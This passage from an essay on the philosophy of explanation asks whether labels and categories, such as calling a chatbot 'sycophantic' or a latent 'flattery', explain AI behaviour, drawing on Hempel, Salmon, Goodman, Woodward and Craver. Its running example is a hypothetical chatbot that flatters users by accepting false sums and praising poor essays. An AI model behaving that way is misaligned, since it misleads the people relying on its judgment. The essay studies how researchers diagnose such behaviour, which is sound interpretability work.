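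Reminding people what a label means did not work. Aslanov and Guerra asked students to choose the definition of a term immediately before rating a tautology that used it. The 46 students included in the analysis still rated the tautology 0.56 points above an open restatement. In a second experiment, 28 students saw the correct definition on the same screen as the tautology, and the difference was 0.98 points.

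These results support checking an explanation for circularity by writing out the definition in place of the label. Students found open restatements, such as "because it is an electrically charged atom", clearly less satisfying than "because it is an ion", even with the definition in front of them. Aslanov and Guerra did not test whether writing out the restatement would change anyone's opinion of the original explanation.

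### Whether the results apply to interpretability researchers

None of these experiments studied interpretability researchers. The participants were mostly students or members of the public recruited online, and they judged explanations of odd behaviour, illnesses and scientific facts. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that better-informed or more sceptical readers might react differently, since the effect probably depends on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant. A researcher may know enough to judge whether it is.

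The closest evidence about experts comes from Hemmatian and colleagues, who also tested mental health professionals. The professionals generally gave uninformative labels low ratings but still preferred those in common use. This preference disappeared when the researchers drew their attention to the difference between the labels, while laypeople's preference persisted. This suggests that expertise reduces the effect without removing it, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039).

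The labels also differ. "Depathapy" and "bensatonicity" meant nothing to anyone, whereas "flattery" is an ordinary word, and a researcher already knows a good deal about why people flatter each other. She might use that knowledge to fill the gap in the analyst's explanation, even if none of it applies to the chatbot. The studies did not test this. They also measured how people rated explanations, not what they did next. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest, but did not test, that jargon may lead people to stop looking for information too early. That would be the more serious problem for a developer trying to fix the chatbot.

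## Checking what the classification adds to what was already known

If the teacher calls the chatbot sycophantic because it accepts false sums, her explanation of its praise is no longer circular. But she may still learn nothing new from the classification. Whether she does depends on how people learn about a thing by categorizing it.

### Finding the old in the new

The philosopher Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle in the 1920s and 1930s, thought that all knowledge involves classification. In *Knowing by means of images*, a chapter of his *General Theory of Knowledge* (1918), he writes that to know a thing is to recognise it, or find it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moritz Schlick* gives his example of something approaching from a distance. You recognise it first as an animal, then as a dog, and finally as your own dog Fritz, each time finding something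 familiar in what you see. Schlick thought physicists did the same when they recognised light as a wave, and later as an electromagnetic wave.

He also wanted knowledge to be economical. On his account, we know the world when we can designate everything in it completely and uniquely, using as few concepts as possible. Both conditions are necessary. The single concept "thing" covers everything but does not distinguish Fritz from a horse, and if we gave every object its own name, we would never recognise one object as being like another.

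In a later chapter, *What knowledge is not*, Schlick expects readers to be disappointed that knowing things only means designating them, because they want a closer union with the things themselves. He replies in an essay from the winter of 1926–27, *Does Science Describe or Explain?* Someone lying on his back, absorbed in the blue of the sky, is as close to that blue as anyone can be, but being close to it doesn't explain anything. We are also directly acquainted with our own thoughts and feelings, yet we still need psychology to explain how our minds work.

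Prediction is more central to the essay than to the book. Schlick describes knowledge as "calling new things by old names", and the old names are useful because we already have experience of the things they name. Once people recognised lightning as an electric discharge, they could use what they knew about laboratory sparks to protect their houses. Someone who recognises an animal as a lion expects it to attack, but would expect an antelope to run away. Schlick concludes that science explains things by describing them, because a good description gives a rule for how they will behave.

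On this view, a new name for a new thing is of little use. An example is "depathapy", a disorder that Giffin and colleagues invented. Their participants knew of no earlier cases, so they could infer nothing from the name that they could not infer from its definition.

### Explaining what happened

Dray defended classification without appealing to prediction. In *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, he said that explanations often answer "what" questions. He later gave the example of Muir's remark that the enclosures, new industry and better roads were a social revolution. Dray thought that if such an explanation needs a generalisation at all, it needs one of the form "x, y and z amount to a Q". Such a generalisation lets historians refer to several events collectively, but it does not imply that one sort of event leads to another.

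Dray also argued that the concept does not depend on a hidden law, which would presumably be that a revolution follows whenever certain conditions hold. A historian who explains what happened in France in 1789 as a revolution is not claiming that the same conditions always produce one.

Hempel replied that a law can also concern what follows from belonging to a category. The generalisations behind a diagnosis of measles are about what happens to people who have measles, not how they caught it. Similarly, historians could use "revolution" in a technical sense, for a process with characteristic stages. The classification would then partly explain some of the events of 1789, because they would fit the pattern. Hempel thought that without such a pattern, calling the events a revolution only describes them vaguely.

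Hempel read Muir in the same way. Just after mentioning the social revolution, Muir adds that Britain's old order was being transformed and that the political system would inevitably have to adjust. Hempel took this to suggest that the new roads and enclosures were early signs of a larger process, much as spots inside the cheeks are early signs of measles. He thought Muir's remark had little explanatory value, and that whatever it had came from this suggestion.

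Even if Hempel's reply is right, a reader may learn something from a classification without laws. She may have known about the roads and the enclosures for years without noticing that together they changed the whole order of society. But calling these changes a "social revolution" helps her judge whether political reform was likely to follow only if she knows something about what followed other social revolutions.

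### What the label adds to the facts behind it

A short calculation makes this point precise. Let D stand for the facts that someone used to assign a label, C for the statement that the label applies, and E for a further property that she wants to know about. P(E | D) is the probability of E given D. If the label depends on D alone, then anyone who knows D can work out whether it applies. When it does, P(C | D) = 1. This means that, given D, E cannot occur without C, so

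P(E and C | D) = P(E | D)

From the definition of conditional probability, it follows that

P(E | D, C) = P(E and C | D) / P(C | D) = P(E | D) / 1 = P(E | D)

So someone who knows D, and knows how D bears on E, should give E the same probability before and after she hears the label. For example, suppose the teacher calls the chatbot sycophantic only because she has watched it accept five false sums. The label gives her no additional reason to expect it to praise a poor essay.

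The result holds only if the label carries no information beyond D. If an engineer who has studied the chatbot's training calls it sycophantic, the teacher can reasonably become more confident that it will praise the essay, because his choice of word is evidence of something she has not seen.

The calculation also assumes that the person has worked out everything that follows from D. People rarely have, so Muir's remark can help a reader who already knew all the events, just as learning the total can help someone who already has the figures.

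Finally, the calculation assumes that the person knows how D bears on E. The teacher probably doesn't know whether chatbots that accept false sums also praise poor essays. If she looks up "sycophantic chatbots" and finds that researchers tested 50 chatbots that accept false sums, and that 40 of them praised poor essays, she learns something important, but she learns it from the tests, which the word only helped her find.

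### An invented class of attention heads

An example from inside a language model makes it easier to see how much a classification adds. An attention head is a component that carries information from one place in a text to another, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. The example uses an invented class, "bracket heads", though researchers have named several real ones.

A researcher calls a head a bracket head if it draws mainly on the matching opening bracket whenever the text reaches a closing bracket. She wants to know whether a head also has property E, meaning that the model gets worse at closing quotation marks when she switches the head off. Suppose 10 per cent of all heads have this property, but her colleagues have found it in 18 of the 20 bracket heads they tested.

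She examines a new head and finds that it is a bracket head. This raises her best estimate of the probability of E from 0.1 to 18/20, or 0.9.

We can measure the improvement by how surprised she should be if she then switches the head off and observes E. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so the surprise of a fair coin landing heads is one bit.

- Without the classification: −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.32 bits
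- With the classification: −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits

The difference is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If the head lacks the property, the classification makes her more surprised by the same amount. If 90 per cent of bracket heads have the property, her average gain is 0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17, or about 2.5 bits.

All of this gain comes from the tests on the other 20 heads. She would have made the same prediction if her colleagues had called the class G0034, the kind of meaningless name that McDermott recommended. If they had tested no bracket heads, she would have had no reason to change her estimate from 0.1 unless she knew something else that linked brackets to quotation marks.

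The estimate of 0.9 is also uncertain. With only 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.7 and 0.97. And if her colleagues looked for bracket heads only among heads they already knew to affect punctuation, E may be much less common among other bracket heads.

The average for all heads is not always the right starting point either. Suppose the researcher already knew that the new head was in the model's fifth layer, and that 90 per cent of the heads in that layer have E, among bracket heads and other heads alike. She should then have started from 0.9, and the classification would not have changed her estimate. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity rests on a similar idea.

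### When the property is part of the criterion

Now suppose her colleagues add a condition to the definition of a bracket head. It must still draw on the matching bracket, but switching it off must also make the model worse at closing quotation marks. Every bracket head now has E by definition, so the success rate rises from 90 to 100 per cent.

The new definition is useless for predicting E, because the researcher cannot call the new head a bracket head until she has switched it off and seen what happens to the quotation marks. By then she knows that the head has E, so the probability is 1 both before and after she applies the label, and the gain is log₂(1/1) = 0.

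This can happen without anyone rewriting the definition. Her colleagues might decide that the two heads that lacked E "weren't really bracket heads" and report that all 18 genuine bracket heads have the property. But the researcher cannot tell whether the new head is genuine except by testing it for E. The revised figure would help her only if her colleagues had found another difference between the two exceptions and the rest, such as how they respond to nested brackets, and had checked that this difference also picks out exceptions among heads they had not yet tested.

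The teacher can make the same mistake with chatbots. If she finds one that accepts false sums but criticises poor essays, she may conclude that it is not truly sycophantic. Each time she excludes a chatbot this way, her rule that sycophantic chatbots praise poor work becomes harder to refute and less useful for predicting what a new chatbot will do.

### Which categories support predictions

A category is most useful when we can identify its members by one property and expect them to have others. Hempel illustrates this with magnets. We can identify an iron bar as magnetic if one end attracts the north pole of a compass needle and repels the south pole, while the other end does the opposite. We also expect a magnetic bar to attract iron filings to its ends. Either statement could pass for part of the definition of "magnetic", but together they imply that any iron bar that passes the compass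 test will attract filings, and an experiment could show that to be false.

Some categories tell us more about their members than others. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill contrasts white things with kinds such as sulphur and phosphorus. White things have little in common apart from their whiteness, so studying snow teaches us almost nothing about chalk. But chemists who had studied sulphur for generations were still finding new properties that all samples of it share. Mill thought that only categories like sulphur mark real kinds.

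Goodman similarly distinguishes projectible generalisations from others. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, other pieces probably do too, but one man in a room being a third son is no reason to think the other men are.

Counting cases does not tell us which categories are projectible, meaning that we can reliably extend them from examined cases to new ones. Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. If we extend "green" to the remaining emeralds, we expect them to be green, but if we extend "grue", we expect them to be blue.

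We can do the same with the bracket heads. Call a head "brack" if somebody tested it before today and it has E, or if nobody did and it lacks E. Of the 20 heads that the researcher's colleagues tested, 18 are brack. If she concludes that the new head is probably brack too, she should expect it to lack E, even though she has used the same tests as before.

Goodman's own solution is to prefer terms that people have often used successfully in past generalisations, which favours "green" over "grue". But this gives little guidance about terms that researchers have only just introduced, such as "bracket head", which has almost no history. It also gives little guidance about applying "flattery" to latents, because the word's past use has been about people.

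The philosopher Richard Boyd's account helps more with new categories. On his view, many natural kinds are clusters of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. The properties may have a common cause, or some may help to produce others. Cats, for instance, tend to have whiskers, claws and the same organs because they share ancestors and develop in similar ways. A vet can therefore use what she has learned from other cats to treat a new one, even one born without a tail.

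Boyd's account can refute "grue" only by relying on earlier generalisations, because our beliefs about what holds a cluster together rest on them. But it gives the researcher something to investigate. Training may have produced heads that find the start of whatever is still open, whether a bracket or a quotation. That would be a reason to expect E in other bracket heads. If instead all 20 heads came from one model that was trained on many texts with quotations inside brackets, the pattern might not hold in another model.

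A category can also support generalizations about some properties and not others. Even if bracket heads reliably help with quotation marks, they may respond to names or numbers in unrelated ways. Asking which further properties a category helps us predict, and in which models, is therefore more useful than asking whether the category is real.

### Asking people to explain

People have to notice a pattern before they can use it, and evidence suggests that trying to explain something helps them notice. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed people eight imaginary robots, four "glorps" and four "drents". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape sorted six correctly. A less obvious rule sorted all eight. The glorps had pointy feet and the drents had flat ones, although no two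 robots had feet of the same shape.

Some participants had to explain why robots might belong to their categories. The others had a different task, which varied between the three experiments. Afterwards, everyone sorted new robots and reported what they thought distinguished the two categories.

| The other task | Explainers who reported the foot rule | Others who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
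| Describing each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thinking aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Studying freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

In the first experiment, participants who described the robots mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, so the explainers did not succeed by paying more attention to feet. The describers usually named a particular shape, such as a triangle, while the explainers were more likely to use general terms such as "pointy". The explainers also used more general terms for colour, where there was no rule to find.

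It is also unlikely that the request to explain simply alerted people that there was a rule. In the second and third experiments, everyone knew they would have to classify robots later. In the third, explainers were no more confident than the others that a single feature separated the two categories.

Williams and Lombrozo conclude that people who try to explain something look for a general pattern that it fits, and prefer patterns that cover more cases. The benefit was limited, since most explainers in every experiment missed the foot rule. In the first experiment, participants who had described the robots were also better than explainers at recognising most of them later.

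These experiments had a perfect rule for people to find. Williams and Lombrozo warn that if there is no real pattern, or people have seen only a few unrepresentative cases, trying to explain the cases may lead them to a false pattern. They did not test this, but it is a plausible danger for someone trying to explain three odd replies from a chatbot.

A meaningful label can influence which pattern people find. In *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, Williams and Lombrozo (2013) gave some participants nonsense labels for robots and others meaningful labels such as "indoor" and "outdoor". Participants could connect the meaningful labels with the shape of the robots' feet, since flat and pointy feet might suit different surfaces. Those who had meaningful labels and had to explain were the most likely to discover the pattern that fitted their existing knowledge. But explainers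 were no more likely than others to discover several patterns.

The label helped in this case because it suggested a real pattern. An analyst who sees a latent labeled "flattery" may likewise look for patterns he knows from human flattery. If the latent responds to something else that often accompanies compliments, such as exclamation marks, a meaningless label might help him more.

### Expecting something and knowing why it happened

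A category may support excellent predictions without explaining why they come true. Dray described a car engine that stops because of a leak in its oil reservoir. Suppose it is a law that such a leak makes the engine of any properly built car fail. A driver who knows this law and sees the leak can predict the failure but may still not understand it. According to Dray, she would understand it if she could follow the steps from the leak to the failure. The oil drains away, so the pistons and cylinders lose their lubrication. Friction then heats them, and they expand until they lock together.

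Hempel agreed that the step-by-step account explains more, but he did not think this counted against covering laws, because each step has its own law. These laws also explain why oil leaks generally make engines fail, which the driver's law cannot do.

The rule about bracket heads is like the driver's law. It gives the researcher good reason to expect that switching off the new head will affect quotation marks, but she does not know what the head contributes when the model closes a quotation.

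Schlick would have denied that anything is missing once we know the complete laws of a thing's behaviour. He held that a question has a definite meaning only if someone could in principle test an answer to it, and that these laws answer every such question. But a record of which properties occur together is not a complete set of laws. Suppose the teacher learns that 18 of 20 chatbots that accept false sums also praise poor essays. She can warn her students not to trust praise from a chatbot that accepts false sums. But a developer who wants to stop the praise cannot tell from this record whether training the chatbot to reject false sums would help, because the two habits might have separate causes.

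## Checking that the category makes a difference: causes, wider patterns and mechanisms

Suppose the developer trains the chatbot to reject false sums, and it still praises poor essays. The teacher had classified the chatbot correctly, and she was right that most chatbots that accept false sums also praise poor work. But accepting false sums did not cause the praise. Critics of the covering-law account used simpler examples to show that a correct classification and a true law can fail to explain an outcome, even if the law has no exceptions.

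### A flagpole and its shadow

A flagpole is 10 metres tall, and the sun is about 27 degrees above the horizon, an angle whose tangent is 0.5. Because light travels in straight lines, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length

s = h / tan θ = 10 / 0.5 = 20 metres

This deduction explains the length of the shadow. But we can rearrange the equation and deduce the height of the pole:

h = s × tan θ = 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres

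Both deductions meet Hempel and Oppenheim's four requirements, but nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 20 metres long. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Kitcher credits this problem to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, who raised it in the early 1960s.

A categorical explanation can fail in the same way. We can call a pole "long-shadowed" if it casts a 20-metre shadow when the sun is at this angle. "This pole is 10 metres tall because it is long-shadowed" is not circular, since the criterion mentions only the shadow. It is also informative, because someone who had seen only the shadow could work out the height, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

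The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested that the direction of an explanation depends on what people want to know. In his story, somebody chose a tower's height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, so the shadow seems to explain the height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the obvious reply that the desire for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. If the builder had miscalculated and the shadow had been too short, the desire for it would still explain the tower's height.

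### Pills that make no difference

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, gave an example in which the category is irrelevant:

- L: No man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant.
- C: John Jones is a man who regularly takes birth-control pills.
- E: John Jones does not become pregnant.

The premises are true, and the deduction needs L. But Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills either. Salmon concluded that irrelevant premises are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". He would therefore reject the explanation that salt dissolved because it was "hexed" salt. Erasmus and colleagues consider it a poor explanation, but still an explanation.

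Salmon proposed a test for relevance. Let B be a class of cases, C a further category and E the outcome. C is relevant to E within B only if

P(E | C and B) ≠ P(E | B)

The probability of pregnancy is 0 both for men who take birth-control pills and for men in general, so the pills are irrelevant for men. Among women, the two probabilities differ unless every woman takes the pills. The category "takes birth-control pills" can therefore help to explain why a woman is not pregnant, but not why Jones, a man, is not.

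The result depends on the choice of B. If B contains both men and women, taking the pills may change the probability of pregnancy, so the category would seem relevant even to Jones. Salmon therefore required us to keep dividing the class until no further property changes the probability within any group. For example, suppose penicillin speeds up recovery from a throat infection unless the bacteria are resistant, and nothing else affects recovery. This gives two groups, patients who took penicillin for a non-resistant infection and all other patients. To explain why one patient recovered quickly, we give the probability of quick recovery among all patients and in each group, and say which group he belongs to.

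The teacher can use this test to find a gap in her evidence. Suppose again that 40 out of 50 chatbots that accept false sums praise poor essays. She also needs to know what percentage of chatbots that reject false sums praise poor essays. If it is also 80 per cent, accepting false sums is as irrelevant to the praise as the pills are in Jones's case.

The test does not require a high probability, so syphilis is relevant to paresis even though few people with syphilis develop paresis. On this view, unlike Hempel's, a doctor who mentions a patient's syphilis has given part of an explanation.

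However, the same facts can now explain opposite outcomes. Suppose patients in the treated, non-resistant group have a 20 per cent chance of recovering quickly. Salmon accepted that membership of this group explains a quick recovery if one occurs, and a slow recovery if it doesn't. The Encyclopedia mentions an alternative view that such facts explain only the probability, not what happened to a particular patient.

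### A barometer and a storm

A category can pass Salmon's basic test without being a cause. Suppose that air pressure drops sharply on 20 per cent of days, and that a storm follows on 75 per cent of these days and on 5 per cent of the others. A barometer's needle falls on 90 per cent of the days when the pressure drops and on 5 per cent of the others. Its errors are unrelated to whether a storm follows.

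- P(storm) = 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.19
- P(needle falls) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22
- P(storm | needle falls) = (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05) / 0.22 ≈ 0.62

A storm is more than three times as likely when a barometer's needle is falling, but the falling needle does not cause the storm. Siegel and Craver point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that the storm would come even if somebody destroyed every barometer.

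The correlation between the barometer needle and storms disappears when we separate the days when the air pressure drops from the days when it doesn't. On days when the pressure drops, the probability of a storm is 0.75 whether or not the needle falls. But we can only separate the days this way if we thought to measure the pressure. Even with all the measurements, the probabilities do not show what causes what. They would be the same if the falling needle lowered the air pressure and the low pressure then caused the storm.

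Salmon once hoped to define causes using probabilities alone. Salmon (1990) recalls in *Scientific Explanation* that by 1980 this no longer seemed possible to him. He turned to physical processes that carry changes from one place to another, as a moving billiard ball carries a scratch.

But tracing a process does not show which of its properties matter. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a cue ball can carry both chalk and momentum into a collision, and only the momentum explains how the balls move afterwards. Similarly, we could trace Jones's pills as they dissolve and enter his bloodstream, and this real causal process would still be irrelevant to his not being pregnant.

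### Changing one thing from outside

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, ask what would happen if we changed the supposed cause. In its simplest form, an explanation on their account has three lines:

- X = x: the actual value of the variable that does the explaining
- Y = g(X): a generalisation about how the outcome depends on it
- therefore Y = y: the actual outcome

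The values must be at least approximately true, and the generalisation must still hold under some "testing interventions". An intervention changes X without affecting Y except through X. It is a testing intervention if the generalisation implies that this change in X will change Y.

Their example is a plant whose height depends on how much water (X₁) and fertiliser (X₂) it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

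U stands for unknown influences. Suppose that a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre and a₂ is 0.5 centimetres per gram. With 3 more litres of water and 4 more grams of fertiliser, the plant should grow 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 centimetres taller. If it would grow about that much taller, the formula helps to explain its height. The formula need not be a law, and it may fail for other plants or for very large amounts of water. Watering the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it would not be an intervention on the amount of water, because the damage also affects its height.

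The same test separates the good explanations from the bad ones in the earlier examples:

| Proposed explanation | Change from outside | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shadow is 20 metres long because the pole is 10 metres tall. | Cut the pole to 5 metres. | The shadow shrinks to 10 metres. |
| The pole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 20 metres long. | Shorten the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end. | The pole is still 10 metres tall. |
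| Jones is not pregnant because he takes the pills. | Replace the pills with sugar. | He is still not pregnant. |
| The storm came because the needle fell. | Hold the needle in place. | The storm still comes. |

It also gives a reason for saying that a pendulum's length explains how long each swing takes, and not the reverse. Attaching a motor to make the pendulum swing faster would not shorten the pendulum. Hempel doubted that we have such a reason.

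Some explanations that cite a category are easy to test. If a key conducts electricity because it is metal, a plastic key of the same shape should not conduct, and it doesn't. It is harder to test whether the chatbot praises poor essays because it accepts incorrect sums. The developer can train it to reject them, but the training might also make it less sycophantic in general. If the praise then stopped, she could not tell whether accepting incorrect sums had been the cause, because the training might have stopped the praise in some other way.

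The experimenter's claim is better supported, because she suppressed a direction in the activations and the praise disappeared. This supports her claim as long as suppressing the direction did not disrupt something else the chatbot needs to write praise. The analyst only observed that his "flattery" latent was active, so the latent may be like the barometer's needle, which moves before a storm but does not cause it.

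A category can also be too coarse. Hitchcock and Woodward note that the total amount of water does not determine a plant's height, since pouring it all on at the end of the season has little effect. The category "sycophantic" may be too coarse in the same way. Suppose that rewarding a chatbot for agreement and rewarding it for compliments both make it sycophantic, but only one of them makes it praise poor essays. The developer then needs to know which reward the chatbot received.

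### What a law depends on

Interventions also help distinguish a real explanation of a law from a deduction that merely adds an unrelated law, a problem Hempel and Oppenheim left unsolved. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that Newton's laws, which explain Galileo's law of falling bodies, include the Earth's mass and radius as variables. If someone could change the Earth's mass, falling bodies would accelerate at a different rate, which we could calculate from Newton's laws. Newton's laws therefore show what Galileo's law depends on, while adding a law about gases to Galileo's law does not.

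For the same reason, "This chatbot habitually praises poor work, and metals conduct electricity" does not explain the chatbot's habit. To explain it, the teacher needs to identify a factor, such as how often training rewarded praise, that would strengthen, weaken or remove the habit if changed.

Hitchcock and Woodward think an explanation is deeper when it covers more changes to the thing being explained, but not when it merely applies to more kinds of things. They imagine two circuits of nerve cells, one found in animals as different as snails and humans, the other in only one species of snail. If generalisations about the two circuits hold under the same interventions, they explain equally well.

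### Fewer facts to take for granted

Unificationists think breadth does matter. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that expecting something is not the same as understanding it, as the barometer shows. In his view, science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation.

His main example is the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. Before this theory, physicists had to accept three separate facts:

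- Gases approximately obey the Boyle-Charles law, which relates their pressure, volume and temperature.
- They obey Graham's law, which concerns how fast they diffuse.
- They have certain heat capacities, meaning that particular amounts of heat are needed to warm them.

All three follow if the molecules obey the laws of mechanics, so we have to accept only one fact. These laws also account for the motion of planets and falling bodies. Friedman says that if the theory had yielded only the Boyle-Charles law, it would have replaced one unexplained fact with another and added nothing to our understanding.

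He needs a way of counting facts, because anyone could join several laws with "and" and call the result one law. He therefore counts a statement as several laws if we can divide it into parts and have sufficient evidence for any one part without having sufficient evidence for the whole.

Salmon objects that almost any law would count as several on this criterion. We can divide Newton's law of gravitation into a law about pairs of huge bodies, one about a huge body and a small one, and one about pairs of small bodies. The motions of the planets support the first, falling apples the second, and laboratory experiments the third. If even this law counts as several, we cannot use Friedman's method to show that Newton reduced the number of laws.

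Kitcher counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks and rules for filling them. For example, "organisms with two copies of A develop P" becomes a sentence about sickle-cell anaemia when we replace A with the gene variant responsible and P with the disease. The best set contains a few patterns with strict rules and yields as many conclusions as possible. For Kitcher, an argument explains its conclusion only if it uses a pattern from this set.

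This gives him a reply about the flagpole. We usually explain an object's size by how it came into being and what has happened to it since. That pattern works for poles, mountains and stars. Adding a pattern for deducing sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions. If we used the shadow pattern instead, we could not explain the sizes of the many objects that cast no suitable shadow. Similarly, being male explains why no man becomes pregnant, whereas the pills could explain only a few cases.

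### Cheap patterns and backward patterns

Unification can be too easy. The pattern "P, therefore P" yields every fact we accept, and Kitcher has to demand strict rules to exclude it. A less obvious case is "the chatbot did A because it has a tendency to do A", which fits everything any chatbot does. This pattern is slightly stricter, because A must be a kind of behaviour. Kitcher has no general method for weighing strictness against the number of patterns and conclusions, so it is unclear how strict a pattern must be.

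Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that unification also cannot settle the direction of an explanation. The Encyclopedia illustrates his objection with the solar system. Newton's laws let us deduce the planets' positions and velocities next year from those today, or today's from next year's. Both deductions use the same laws and the same kinds of facts, and there are as many deductions in one direction as in the other. Yet we normally think that the present explains the future and not the other way round. A unificationist could deny any difference at the level of basic physics, but Kitcher wanted to account for our ordinary judgements about causes.

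Hitchcock and Woodward argue that Kitcher faces a dilemma. To reject the explanation that mentions Jones's pills, he must say that an argument explains nothing if a more unifying one is available. But then Galileo's law cannot explain why a stone took three seconds to fall, because Newton's laws unify more. If he instead allows less unifying arguments to explain a little, the argument that mentions the pills also explains a little.

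These objections make unification a poor test of whether a category is relevant to an outcome. The teacher could group agreement, praise and flattery under "sycophancy" without knowing whether any of them share a cause. Unification can still be valuable. Reducing three facts about gases to one was a real advance, whatever the correct way of counting facts.

### Effects that need explaining

Psychologists often name the regularities they discover. In the McGurk effect, for example, someone watching a speaker's mouth hears a consonant like the one the mouth appears to be making. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues that such an effect is something to be explained. Saying that a person misheard a consonant because of the McGurk effect only repeats that people mishear consonants in this way. He compares it to saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has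 a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to cause sleep.

Cummins thinks the same is true of laws generally, which tell us what happens but not how or why. In the nineteenth century, Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

The result is in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. For n = 3, the formula gives 3645.6 × 9/5 ≈ 6562, the wavelength of a red line in hydrogen's spectrum. This is an excellent prediction, but it doesn't explain why the line is there. Physicists couldn't derive the formula from anything else until Niels Bohr developed his theory of the atom.

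People can predict a phenomenon without understanding it. They used tables to predict the tides for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the predictions. Understanding a phenomenon also does not always let us predict it. We understand why a falling leaf swirls, but we cannot predict its path.

To explain an ability, Cummins breaks it down into simpler abilities and shows how they combine. He compares two machines that multiply. One uses the method taught in schools, and the other repeatedly adds a number to itself. Both give the same answers, but the machine that adds takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12. The school method takes about the same time for both, because 12 and 24 have the same number of digits. These timings depend on how each machine works, so they can help us find out which method a machine uses. They are not conclusive,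 since someone could build a machine that uses the school method but delays its answers to imitate the other one.

Cummins goes too far when he denies that laws explain. Siegel and Craver use the example of Anna, whose balloon popped after she heated it with a hair dryer. The gas law helps explain why it popped, because it shows how heating the gas affects its volume. It does not explain why gases expand when heated, since that is the regularity it describes.

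The same is true of the McGurk effect. A person may have heard the wrong consonant because she was watching a mouth that seemed to make it. If she had closed her eyes, she would have heard the sound correctly, so watching the mouth explains what she heard on that occasion, but not how sight affects hearing. The teacher's generalisation about chatbots could likewise help to explain a single reply if it identified something that made a difference to the praise, but it could not explain the habit it describes.

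### Parts, activities and organisation

Mechanists explain a regularity by describing the mechanism that produces it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) takes its definition of a mechanism from the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. To explain how a kidney regulates the concentration of salts in the blood, for instance, we would identify its parts, say what each does, and show how their arrangement makes regulation possible.

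Craver calls an incomplete account of a mechanism a sketch, and he calls words such as "process", "encode" and "represent" "filler terms" when they stand in for activities that nobody has described. Suppose the experimenter says that one part of the chatbot detects a student's wish for approval, another represents flattery, and a third generates praise. Her account has the form of a mechanism, but it explains little until she says how each part does these things. If "represents flattery" means only that the part is active when the chatbot flatters someone, the phrase doesn't explain the flattery, just as "dormitive virtue" doesn't explain why opium causes sleep.

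Siegel and Craver raise this possibility about research on perception. Some neuroscientists suggest that the brain stores its expectations about the world in the "tuning" of cells in its sensory areas. Siegel and Craver think this proposal is a step towards describing the mechanism, but they leave open whether "tuning" is only a placeholder for a mechanism yet to be found.

A sketch can still explain something. According to Siegel and Craver, an account of how a system works must include some information about its internal organisation, but not every detail. Adding detail does not always improve the account. For example, a container of gas may hold around 10²³ molecules, and a list of their individual paths would not show that countless other paths would have produced the same pressure. The molecules' average behaviour is more informative.

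Mechanists can also accept Hitchcock and Woodward's account. Siegel and Craver use it as a test of causal relevance, and think that describing a mechanism answers a further question, which is why one variable depends on another. Their view also covers the case of Jones's pills. We can describe in detail how his body breaks the pills down, but none of that process belongs to a mechanism for his not being pregnant, because changing it would make no difference to whether he becomes pregnant.

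Some philosophers doubt that an explanation of how a mind works has to identify its parts. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* argues that Cummins's analyses can meet Craver's standards for good explanations without describing any components. A cook's ability to bake a cake, for example, consists of simpler abilities that belong to the whole cook. But Cummins admits that such an analysis must eventually connect with the system itself, because otherwise it may describe a way to perform the task that this system doesn't use.

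### One balloon, two explanations

Salmon compares the two approaches using a friend's experience on an aeroplane. The friend predicted that a boy's helium balloon would move forwards when the plane accelerated for take-off. A flight attendant bet him that it wouldn't, but it did.

One explanation describes the forces. As the plane accelerates, the rear wall pushes on the air in the cabin, so the pressure is higher at the back than at the front. The balloon has less inertia than the air it displaces, and the pressure difference pushes it forwards.

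The other explanation uses Einstein's equivalence principle, that acceleration has the same effects as gravity. When the plane accelerates forwards, everything in the cabin behaves as if there were an extra gravitational pull towards the back. Helium balloons rise against gravity, so this one moves forwards. A unificationist will like this explanation because it treats the balloon's strange movement and its ordinary tendency to rise as the same phenomenon, but a mechanist will say that it leaves out how the air moves the balloon.

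Salmon considers both explanations legitimate and thinks the choice between them depends on the audience. The boy could understand the one about pressure, but probably not the one about relativity. Both support the same categorical explanation, that the balloon moved forwards because it was lighter than the air it displaced. If someone had filled it with a gas heavier than air, it would have moved backwards.

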